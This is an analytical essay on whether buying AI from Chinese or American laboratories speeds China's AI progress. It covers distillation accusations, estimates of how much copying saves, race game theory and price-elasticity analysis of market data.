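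Lindy's savings are more direct evidence, but a saving for one firm doesn't necessarily benefit the country. Suppose Lindy's annual bill fell from $5 million to $500,000. If it had stayed with Anthropic, it would have paid $4.5 million more to another American company, which might have spent some of that money on research. Staying would have left the country worse off only if the higher bill made Lindy do less or close down, or if the more expensive model used more computing power for the same work.

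Cheap models don't always raise productivity either. Jon Gordner, who runs the software startup Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth having if his team then spends two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, expects American developers to respond to Chinese competition. If they cut prices or release good open models, customers will give up less by refusing Chinese ones.

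Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft has been negotiating to host K3. Anthropic would gain customers from a ban. Lambert (2026) said in *6 months to live for open models* that a ban would "demolish the open model economy" in the United States. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

The letters were also about a ban, which would affect every user, not one firm's decision to avoid Chinese models. If one purchase is too small to speed up China's AI progress, one refusal is also too small to weaken the American economy. A fair comparison has to count either one buyer's effect on both countries or all buyers' effects on both.

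How long the harm from a general refusal would last depends on how easily firms could switch models. bturtel thinks switching often takes only a change to one setting in the code. If so, the startups' main problem is price, and that problem would shrink as soon as an American open model could do the same work for about the same cost.

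## The case that buying from home laboratories also speeds the rival

A customer who pays OpenAI or Anthropic instead of using Chinese models might still speed up China's AI. The payment helps an American laboratory build better models, and Chinese laboratories improve sooner by learning from those models. If this is right, a customer who wants to slow China's progress would have to buy less frontier AI from every laboratory, including American ones.

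This argument combines two claims that usually come from different people. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say that American AI progress speeds up progress in other countries. The claim that subscriptions speed up American progress comes mostly from people deciding whether to cancel their own.

### Pause campaigners and worried subscribers

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI. In the discussion under the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI*, she argued that an American pause would slow development worldwide even if no other country joined in, because America's competitors "wouldn't have our frontier research to follow/imitate" and would take longer to reach the same insights. Another participant suggested that a pause in one country could slow another that had been a "fast-follower", copying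 the leader's models and smuggling its chips.

Other pause campaigners don't rely on this argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who both want the major powers to stop together. A joint stop would slow China directly, whether or not it imitates America.

The people asking whether to pay for AI were mostly worried about OpenAI's conduct or AI becoming dangerous, rather than China. In *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, several readers said they had cancelled ChatGPT after safety researchers left OpenAI. One guessed that a subscription helped the company less through the money than by showing growth and "willingness to pay". A participant in *Boycott OpenAI*, another LessWrong thread, was glad the post had led them to try Claude. But a subscriber who switches from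 ChatGPT to Claude is still paying an American frontier laboratory, so if the imitation argument is right, switching does little to slow the rival.

Some forum members saw no need to cancel their subscriptions. A reply to *Cancelling GPT subscription* on the EA Forum recommended keeping a useful tool and donating to AI safety to make up for the harm. In *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, Brendan Long argued that there was no such harm, because a company that needed another billion dollars would sell more stock. His $20 a month would only let existing shareholders keep slightly more of the company. If he is right, purchases from home laboratories don't advance the frontier and give a rival nothing extra to imitate.

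### Learning from published results and products

If home purchases do advance the frontier, the first way this could help a rival is by showing it what is possible. A laboratory looking for a better training method pays for many experiments that fail. When it releases a product that works, its competitors learn that the goal is achievable and often roughly how to reach it, so they can skip part of the search.

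Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of developers catching up quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in steps before answering, several laboratories produced their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information.

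Following a leading laboratory still takes time and money. Even a laboratory that knew exactly how to reproduce a new model might need three months to train it, while the leader kept improving. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so watching the leader doesn't spare them most of the research.

American laboratories learn from Chinese ones too. DeepSeek has published methods that save computing power, and anyone can use them. This exchange limits how much imitation narrows the gap between the two countries, but Chinese laboratories still advance faster because of what they learn from American ones.

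A home laboratory could slow its competitors by publishing less of its useful research, an option Katja Grace lists in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. But the laboratory can't sell a product without showing customers, and therefore rivals, what the product does.

### What is known about distillation

The second way is distillation, which needs a better model to copy. If American customers help pay for that model, they also help whoever copies it.

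OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China in a memo of 12 February 2026, which described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models (Taipei Times, 2026). On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier to three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of copying on a larger scale.

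| Laboratory | Anthropic's disclosure | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million |

The June figure covers 22 April to 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The September figure, reported by Tom's Hardware in *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, may include some of the exchanges already counted in the June figure. All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

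SCSP also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. This is some of the best evidence that companies copying American models switch to better ones as they are released, since the new model gave MiniMax a better one to learn from.

Customers may sometimes supply the training material themselves. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some laboratories bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. Someone who buys access to Claude from such a reseller could therefore help a Chinese laboratory directly, even if the payment did nothing to advance the frontier.

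The American government has largely accepted the companies' account. Michael Kratsios set out his accusation of industrial-scale copying in a White House memo of 23 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against the practice. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) called distillation the "core" of those companies' strategy and said it had made development significantly faster and cheaper. It advised American laboratories to share information about suspected copying and to make their models' answers less useful to copiers.

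The agencies did not say how many months the copying saved. They repeated Kratsios's charge that Moonshot had used Fable in developing K3, but their account of DeepSeek is less clear. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied for R1 and V3, although both came out months after R1's first release and so could have helped only with later versions.

China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). A commentary from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai suggested that Washington was using the issue of distillation to unite its agencies and companies behind a common agenda.

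### How much a copied model gains

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a laboratory gained from them. Nathan Lambert tried to estimate that gain in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, his own team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax total could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training, when it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

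It is also cheap. At the $4.81 per million tokens given earlier for GPT-5.2, 400 billion tokens would cost about $1.9 million. Claude may cost more, but the total would still be far smaller than Chinese laboratories' funding rounds.

Epoch AI made a rough estimate of the benefit in computing power. It looked at versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, copying seemed to replace more than a hundred times as much computing power in early training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it replaced only several times as much. Small copies lost much more on the science questions:

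| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the original | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen copy | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen copy | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen copy | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI's best guess was that distillation reduces the computing power needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but less than tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation alone probably wouldn't have let either company catch up.

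Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If multiplying computing power by the same factor always adds the same amount of time, this threefold saving is worth a little under half of that, or very roughly 6 to 11 months. A laboratory now six months behind would then be 12 to 17 months behind without distillation. Lambert would probably think this estimate too high. He doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in the later training of Chinese models, and he did not expect its effect to be easy to measure as a time gap.

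His main reason is that another model's answers can't replace *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures at tasks. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, describes copied data as mostly a starting point for the reinforcement learning that brings the largest gains. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that models trained by imitation tend to do much worse on long tasks.

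A copy can still be better than the original at some things. The White House memo said that copied models don't match the original's full performance, but *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argued that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A laboratory can add its own training to what it copies, which also makes it hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from copying.

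Changes in the gap over time don't settle the matter either. SCSP estimates that the best Chinese models trailed by about 26 points on Epoch's index in September 2023 and by 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, even though Chinese laboratories were still copying. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation and China's own engineering.

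### Refusing Chinese customers

American laboratories have tried to keep their models from Chinese competitors by refusing to sell to them. Anthropic prohibits the use of Claude in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026). In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

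These refusals could slow Chinese laboratories by making American models harder to copy, though Anthropic's figures show that copying continued. They could also help those laboratories by sending them customers. If the lost sales were worth $200 million a year and all the work moved to Chinese models at a quarter of the price, Chinese developers would gain up to $50 million a year. The policy slows China overall only if hindering copying slows the laboratories more than the extra income speeds them up.

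The effect also differs between laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies such as Moonshot copy because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. On this account, better defences would hurt the independents most. The author also noted that Anthropic had not caught the large companies copying, but Anthropic later accused Alibaba of doing so, which weakens that part of the argument.

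### Progress that prompts a rival to spend more

The third way is that American models and revenue show the rival that AI is valuable and could be dangerous in an adversary's hands. The rival's government may then give its laboratories more support, and its investors may expect larger returns, even if the rival learns nothing technical. A subscription contributes to this effect by adding to the visible demand.

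There is some evidence that governments react this way. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Epoch AI saw signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the country was starting to put more emphasis on highly general AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the release of ChatGPT also made members of the Biden administration more concerned about advanced AI. Just Security recalls that many people called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for the United States. But the Biden administration responded partly by restricting China's access to chips, so a government that feels threatened may try to slow its rival as well as speed up its own laboratories. None of these examples shows how much extra money China spent because of American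 progress.

Grace uses a simple game to show when one country's restraint might lead another to hold back. Two countries each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes the other's 10 units. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that the AI destroys everything, which costs each country 10 units. The home country's expected results are:

| Home country's choice | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
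|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

In this game, if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%, each country does best by doing whatever the other does. Below 45%, building is better whatever the other country does, and above 90%, holding back is always better. So American restraint can influence China only if Chinese leaders think the chance is within that range. Alexander believes that, with some exceptions, people in China don't take superintelligence seriously, and leaders who thought that way would build whatever the US did. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little.

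Alexander also discusses the idea that a large American lead would frighten China into working harder on its own chips. He rejects this as a reason to sell chips to China, because selling them would keep the lead small now in the hope of a larger one later. His objection leaves open whether Beijing would respond to a larger lead by spending more.

### What home revenue pays for

Supporters of buying at home can accept that Chinese laboratories imitate American ones. They argue that the money still helps the home laboratory more than the rival, and that the resulting lead is worth having. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for such a lead. It says American laboratories have a "colossal capital advantage" from revenue and financing, while Chinese ones lack the computing power and money to compete. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it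 enforced its chip controls better and reduced distillation.

Anthropic gives three main reasons for wanting this lead. First, it fears that China's government could use the most capable systems to automate repression, and that the governments leading in AI will shape the rules for its use. Second, a lead brings military and technological advantage, because whoever has a new ability first can use it first. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had reached that level first, China's government could have used the model to break into American infrastructure. Third, laboratories in a close race may release models without adequate safety measures, and governments may hesitate to regulate them.

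Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, made a similar argument in his exchange with Elmore. He said that a tighter international race leaves "less slack" for making AI safe, and that the gap would narrow if only the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues that relative position matters throughout the competition because it has no clear finish line, so even a temporary lead would be valuable.

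Revenue can also pay for security. A laboratory needs staff to detect copying and protect its models from theft, and one with other income can afford to offer its strongest model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. There is some evidence that this helps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes only one case of misuse involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case was distillation, however, so the protection was incomplete against the kind of misuse most relevant here.

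Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it would gain from more sales and tighter limits on its competitors. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, argued in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the company holds its position with too much confidence and too little attention to contrary evidence.

A lead may also be short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* points out that ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks did not test Amodei's claim about cyber abilities, and K3 was well behind when the British and American institutes tested it on cyberattacks.

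A lead is also not always worth what a country gives up to get it. In another of Grace's models, a country can put its effort into making AI more capable or making it safer, and half of its safety work also benefits the rival. With one set of plausible numbers, the country does best by putting everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first. The result depends on the numbers, and Grace concludes only that the case for going faster is less obvious than it seems.

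### Whether the rival's speed depends on the leader's position

The disagreement depends largely on what happens to the rival when the leader slows down. Suppose that a home laboratory would reach some level of ability in January 2028 and the rival would reach it six months later, but that enough customers stop buying from the home laboratory to delay it by one month.

| Share of the delay that reaches the rival | Rival's delay | New gap |
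|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 5 months |
| 30% | About 9 days | 5.3 months |
| All | 1 month | 6 months |

If the rival relies entirely on its own work, customers who don't buy from the home laboratories only shorten the home country's lead. If the rival can't advance without the leader, they slow both countries equally and the lead stays the same. Between these extremes, buying from the home laboratories makes the rival's AI arrive sooner and also lengthens the lead. Which effect matters more depends on whether the buyer worries about the rival's abilities or the size of the lead.

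The share of the leader's delay that reaches the rival can grow over time. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and the rival, 7 points behind, keeps up by gaining 8 points a year from its own research and 6 from copying. Suppose also that the gain from copying is proportional to the gap. If the leader loses a month, the rival has slightly less to copy from then on. After *t* years, the share is 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *k* is 6/7, the yearly gain from copying divided by the gap. That is 35% after six months, 58% after one year and 82% after two. If the rival got only 2 of its 14 points from copying, the share would be 25% after one year and 44% after two.

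Nobody has measured the real share. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, as one would expect if Chinese laboratories were following American ones. But the lag would also be steady if the two countries' computing power had grown at similar rates, and Epoch AI tentatively favours that explanation. Z.ai's trouble with its delayed flagship model is better evidence of dependence, because people familiar with the matter blamed the trouble partly on American defences against copying.

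Anthropic and the American security agencies have also strengthened the imitation argument, although they draw a different conclusion from it. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, access to restricted chips and distillation. If distillation matters as much as the agencies say, a good part of what American customers pay to advance the frontier also benefits China. Anthropic proposes stopping the copying rather than the buying, and that would reduce the share of American progress that reaches China.

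Shulman accepted that there was "some truth" in the idea that a follower slows down when the leader does. But he thought the gap would still shrink, and that more of the slowing would come early, when it matters less. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the rival might depend less on the leader in future. Leading laboratories could keep their strongest models to themselves, leaving less to copy, and could use those models to speed up their own research. In both cases, money paid to a home laboratory would increase its lead more than it does now, and would help the rival less.

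## What happens to sales when a customer switches

All sides in this debate have to make an assumption about how much a laboratory's sales change when it gains or loses a customer. The change depends on what the customer uses instead and on how other buyers respond to the computing time the customer gives up.

### How much of a withdrawn purchase is lost

When a customer stops buying a product, economists use a standard formula to estimate how much of the lost sales other buyers make up. The formula uses two *elasticities*. The supply elasticity, *S*, is the percentage by which suppliers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, *D*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Economists usually write the demand elasticity as a negative number, but the formula uses only its size.

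Suppose that customers in a market buy *Q* tokens a month, and that one who bought *q* of them leaves. At the old price, suppliers now have *q* tokens they can't sell, so the price falls by some fraction *x*. Two things then happen:

- Suppliers reduce their output by *S* × *x* × *Q*.
- The remaining buyers increase their purchases by *D* × *x* × *Q*.

The price stops falling when these two changes add up to *q*. The reduction in output is the part of the purchase that is really lost. As a share of *q*, it is:

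*S* / (*S* + *D*)

The remaining buyers make up the rest, *D* / (*S* + *D*), which is the offset. For example, if *S* is 1.5, *D* is 1 and the departing customer bought 1% of all tokens, the price falls by 0.4%. Suppliers cut their output by 0.6%, and other customers buy 0.4% more. So 60% of the purchase is lost, the same share as in the earlier hotel chain example.

A supplier with many idle machines has a very large supply elasticity, so it loses almost the whole sale when a customer switches. A supplier short of chips, as Moonshot was in July 2026, has a supply elasticity near zero and loses almost nothing. American laboratories can run short too, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) listed limited computing power among the threats to Anthropic's lead that spring. A laboratory's supply elasticity rises as it adds machines, so losing a customer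 might cost it nothing this month but the full fee next year.

The formula measures tokens, but a laboratory's research budget depends on money. If a supplier lowers its price for everyone to attract new buyers, it also earns less per token from the customers who stayed. Including that effect, its revenue falls by (1 + *S*) / (*S* + *D*) of the withdrawn payment. When *D* is 1, the supplier loses exactly the withdrawn payment, whatever the supply elasticity, because the other buyers spend the same total and get more tokens for it. When *D* is 0.78 and the supplier cannot change its output, losing a $10,000 customer costs it about $12,800. A shortage of chips therefore fully protects a laboratory's revenue only if customers are waiting to buy at the current price, as they were at Moonshot.

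How suppliers respond to losing a customer depends on whether the model is open or closed. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared prices on OpenRouter from week to week. Prices changed in 10.5% of these comparisons for open models and only 0.9% for closed models, weighted by use. A company that hosts DeepSeek's models will probably adjust its price. OpenAI or Anthropic would more likely keep the price and relax a usage limit or admit more customers.

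### How strongly buyers respond to price

Three studies of OpenRouter give very different demand elasticities. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that hosted the same open model on the same day, which kept the model's quality constant. A host whose price was 1% higher handled about 1.11% fewer tokens. This measures how readily customers move between hosts, and the researchers expect the whole market to respond much less to price. Some of the drop may not reflect customers' decisions, since OpenRouter's software often chooses a host for them, partly on price.

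The second estimate, 0.78, comes from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), by a student at New York University's business school. Individual models' prices barely changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices did change. His result depends on how much AI use he assumed took place outside OpenRouter. He set the total market at twice the use he could observe, and when he tried one and a half times instead, the elasticity rose to 1.10.

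*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found the weakest response to price. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But better models tend to cost more and also attract more users, so this comparison can understate how much price affects use.

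The share of withdrawn tokens that suppliers really lose would be:

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity 0.06 | Demand elasticity 0.78 | Demand elasticity 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change in output possible) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 39% | 31% |
| 2 | 97% | 72% | 64% |
| 10 (plenty of spare capacity) | 99% | 93% | 90% |

The result depends most on the supply elasticity, which none of the three studies estimates. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting companies on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, which is some evidence that hosts of open models can expand over a year or so. The lower rows of the table therefore seem more realistic for hosted models over that period. A Chinese laboratory that runs its own API on scarce chips may be nearer the top row.

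### Where departing customers go

Lisk also estimated that when one product became 1% more expensive, use of another product of the same kind, open or closed, rose by 0.126% on average, while use of a product of the other kind rose by only 0.008%. Someone who leaves DeepSeek over price is therefore more likely to choose another open model than one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so the replacement could easily come from Moonshot or Z.ai, in which case Chinese laboratories as a group might not lose a sale.

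The same pattern reduces the offset for China as a whole. If DeepSeek cuts its price after losing a customer, many of the buyers it attracts will come from other open models, including Chinese ones such as Moonshot's, so part of what DeepSeek regains is lost by other Chinese companies.

Lisk's data end in February 2026, before much of the growth in American use of Chinese models, and they cover customers who reacted to prices. A firm that leaves DeepSeek to avoid Chinese AI won't switch to Moonshot. It will probably switch to an American laboratory or an open model from outside China, or use less AI.

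Switching to an American model can be expensive. Quartz reports that Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, put the price of Chinese open models at 60% to 90% below that of leading American ones. At those prices, tokens that cost the hotel chain $10,000 a month from a Chinese laboratory would cost $25,000 to $100,000 from an American one. If the chain kept to its old budget, it could buy only 10% to 40% as many tokens. It could also look for a cheaper American model.

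*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and more than 95% of the revenue in 2025, although they cost six times as much as open models on average. People often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in those cases would have saved buyers $24.8 billion across the market that year. They suggested that switching costs, brand loyalty or reluctance to use foreign models might have kept buyers from doing so.

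Some customers who leave come back. Aubakirova and colleagues noticed that several groups of DeepSeek users left and partly returned a few months later, apparently after trying other models. If a customer leaves for only a quarter, an estimate based on their monthly bill that assumes they left permanently will overstate the laboratory's lost revenue.

### New use and displaced use

One AI laboratory can gain sales without taking them from another. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin tracked use of existing models on OpenRouter around three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but he saw no obvious change for DeepSeek or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became more popular than its competitors without visibly taking customers from them, so it seems to have mostly attracted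 new use.

Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of launches. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app, gained a large share of usage on OpenRouter within a week, while usage of the other leading models followed its previous trend. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, however, the share of firms using the two most popular models fell steeply after GPT-4o was released. These comparisons can mislead if something else happens in the same week, such as a large app joining the marketplace.

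If cheap Chinese models follow the same pattern as Gemini Flash, Americans use them partly for tasks they wouldn't have paid an American laboratory to do. That weakens the funding argument's third premise, that the customer would otherwise have bought at home. It doesn't weaken the first premise, because a Chinese laboratory that sells access directly earns money from these new tasks as well as from those it takes from American laboratories.

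Companies also add suppliers without dropping old ones. Kharazian (2026) found in Ramp's spending data that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in February, up from 8% a year earlier. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

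A customer that adds a second supplier may still give it very little of the work. In Demirer and colleagues' Azure data, about half of firms used more than one model in mid-2025, but most of those gave over 90% of their use to a single model. The researchers took this as a sign that the firms were experimenting. A company that announces it uses a Chinese model may therefore have moved almost none of its work to that model, or nearly all of it, as Lindy did.

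### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter shows the largest shift towards Chinese models. American companies using it sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, Quartz reports. The share had reached about 58% by mid-July, according to the investor Minevich (2026) in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a slightly higher estimate, 63%, for the first week of July.

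In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens for customers in all countries, up from about 7 trillion in the same week of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens. The other three, all American, handled 19 trillion. Lower-ranked models, some of them probably Chinese too, handled the remaining 80 trillion, so the Chinese share was at least 53%.

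DeepSeek's two most popular models accounted for 80 trillion of that week's tokens, or about 11.5 trillion a day. That is ten times the daily figure given earlier for DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter, and more than the 3 to 10 trillion that Cunningham estimated for all of DeepSeek's API and business customers. Either demand has grown a lot since that estimate, or other companies run much of the traffic.

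These numbers describe an unusual group of customers. OpenRouter's figures exclude requests sent directly to a lab's API, use through most cloud platforms, models that firms run themselves, and apps such as ChatGPT. Nagle and Yue estimate OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1% in 2025. Its customers include many young startups and app developers, and Fradkin found that programming and role-play apps were heavily overrepresented. These customers chose a service that makes it easy to compare prices and change models, so they probably switch more readily than most.

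Token counts by model don't show which company was paid, because many companies can sell the same open model. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models that were each available from at least ten companies.

### Spending in Ramp's data

Chinese models look much less important when measured by spending. Minevich cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of what customers spent there. By those figures, Anthropic's tokens cost about seven times as much on average as other providers' tokens.

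By the same arithmetic, a large share of tokens can bring in little money. If Chinese models handle 58% of tokens at one fifth of the other models' price, they receive about 22% of the spending. At one tenth of the price, they receive 12%. Hosts keep some or all of this spending.

Ramp handles corporate cards and bills for American businesses, so it can see which AI suppliers they pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI in July 2026. Nolan reports that only 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives a later figure of 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses. These figures overstate the use of open models, because the same platforms also sell access to closed ones.

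But Ramp's count can miss Chinese models too. A firm that runs Qwen on rented cloud servers pays its usual cloud bill, and one that buys directly from DeepSeek doesn't need a platform. Some firms do buy directly. *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of "trending" suppliers in June 2026. Fast growth from a low base can put a supplier on such a list, so DeepSeek's income from those firms may still have been small.

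Ramp's index also leaves out how much each firm spends, because it tracks only how many firms pay each supplier, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. According to Kharazian (2026), in *New Frontiers in the AI Trade Part 1*, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. That top 1% spends a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm. If a few of the heaviest spenders moved to Chinese models, American laboratories could lose a lot of revenue while Ramp's count of their customers hardly changed.

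Growth in spending slowed in the autumn. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, and their spending on tokens rose 0.6% in November, when OpenAI lost ground and Anthropic gained (Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*). Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, attributes the slowdown partly to competition from cheaper models.

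However, a cheaper model doesn't have to be Chinese. Kharazian concluded that Chinese and open models were not driving the trends he saw in spending up to the early autumn. Some firms had made a standard model, rather than the most advanced one, the default for all employees. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent with it. A customer can therefore greatly reduce its payments to a home laboratory without leaving it. Claude users in Fradkin's data similarly moved from one Claude model to another.

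### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

In a few cases, many customers or one large customer changed supplier at once, which comes closer to an experiment. The simplest case is Lindy's switch from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, which cut the cost of running its models by about 90%. For every $100 Lindy had paid Anthropic, it then paid about $10 to whoever ran DeepSeek-V4 for it.

NPR doesn't name that company, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek earned anything. If Lindy used DeepSeek's own API, DeepSeek received the $10 and had to pay for the machines out of it. If an American host ran the model, DeepSeek may have received nothing. NPR mentions that many American users rent Chinese models from companies such as Featherless in San Francisco so that their data stays in the United States. Lindy would have a strong reason to do the same, because its assistant reads people's email.

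Anthropic lost the full $100 unless it could sell the capacity to someone else, which it may have been able to do. VentureBeat had described it as short of computing power in May. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June. It rose by another 1.1 points in July. New customers could have used the capacity Lindy gave up. But Anthropic might have found room for them even if Lindy had stayed, in which case Lindy's departure reduced its sales.

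Other startups have looked at the same prices and stayed with American models. Jon Gordner of Comment.io told NPR that OpenAI and Anthropic were subsidising customers like him, because their monthly subscriptions included tokens at a large discount. He expected to start evaluating Chinese models once the subsidy ended. A price rise by American laboratories could therefore lead more customers to switch to Chinese models, even if those models didn't improve.

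### The suspension of Fable 5

The American government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 are useful evidence because customers didn't choose the timing. When customers decide when to leave, it is hard to separate the effect of the switch from the effect of whatever made them want to switch.

Quartz reports that many businesses looked for alternatives, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just become available. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, daily use of GLM-5.2 grew about 27-fold in its first full week, while the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. Average use per customer therefore fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that many new customers were trying the model and had not yet moved their main work to it.

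It is hard to tell how much of this growth the suspension caused. GLM-5.2 would have attracted attention anyway, since it scored within one percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a prominent test of agent tasks at about a fifth of the price. OpenAI also held back several new models at the end of June under government pressure. Customers who lost Fable could still use Anthropic's other models.

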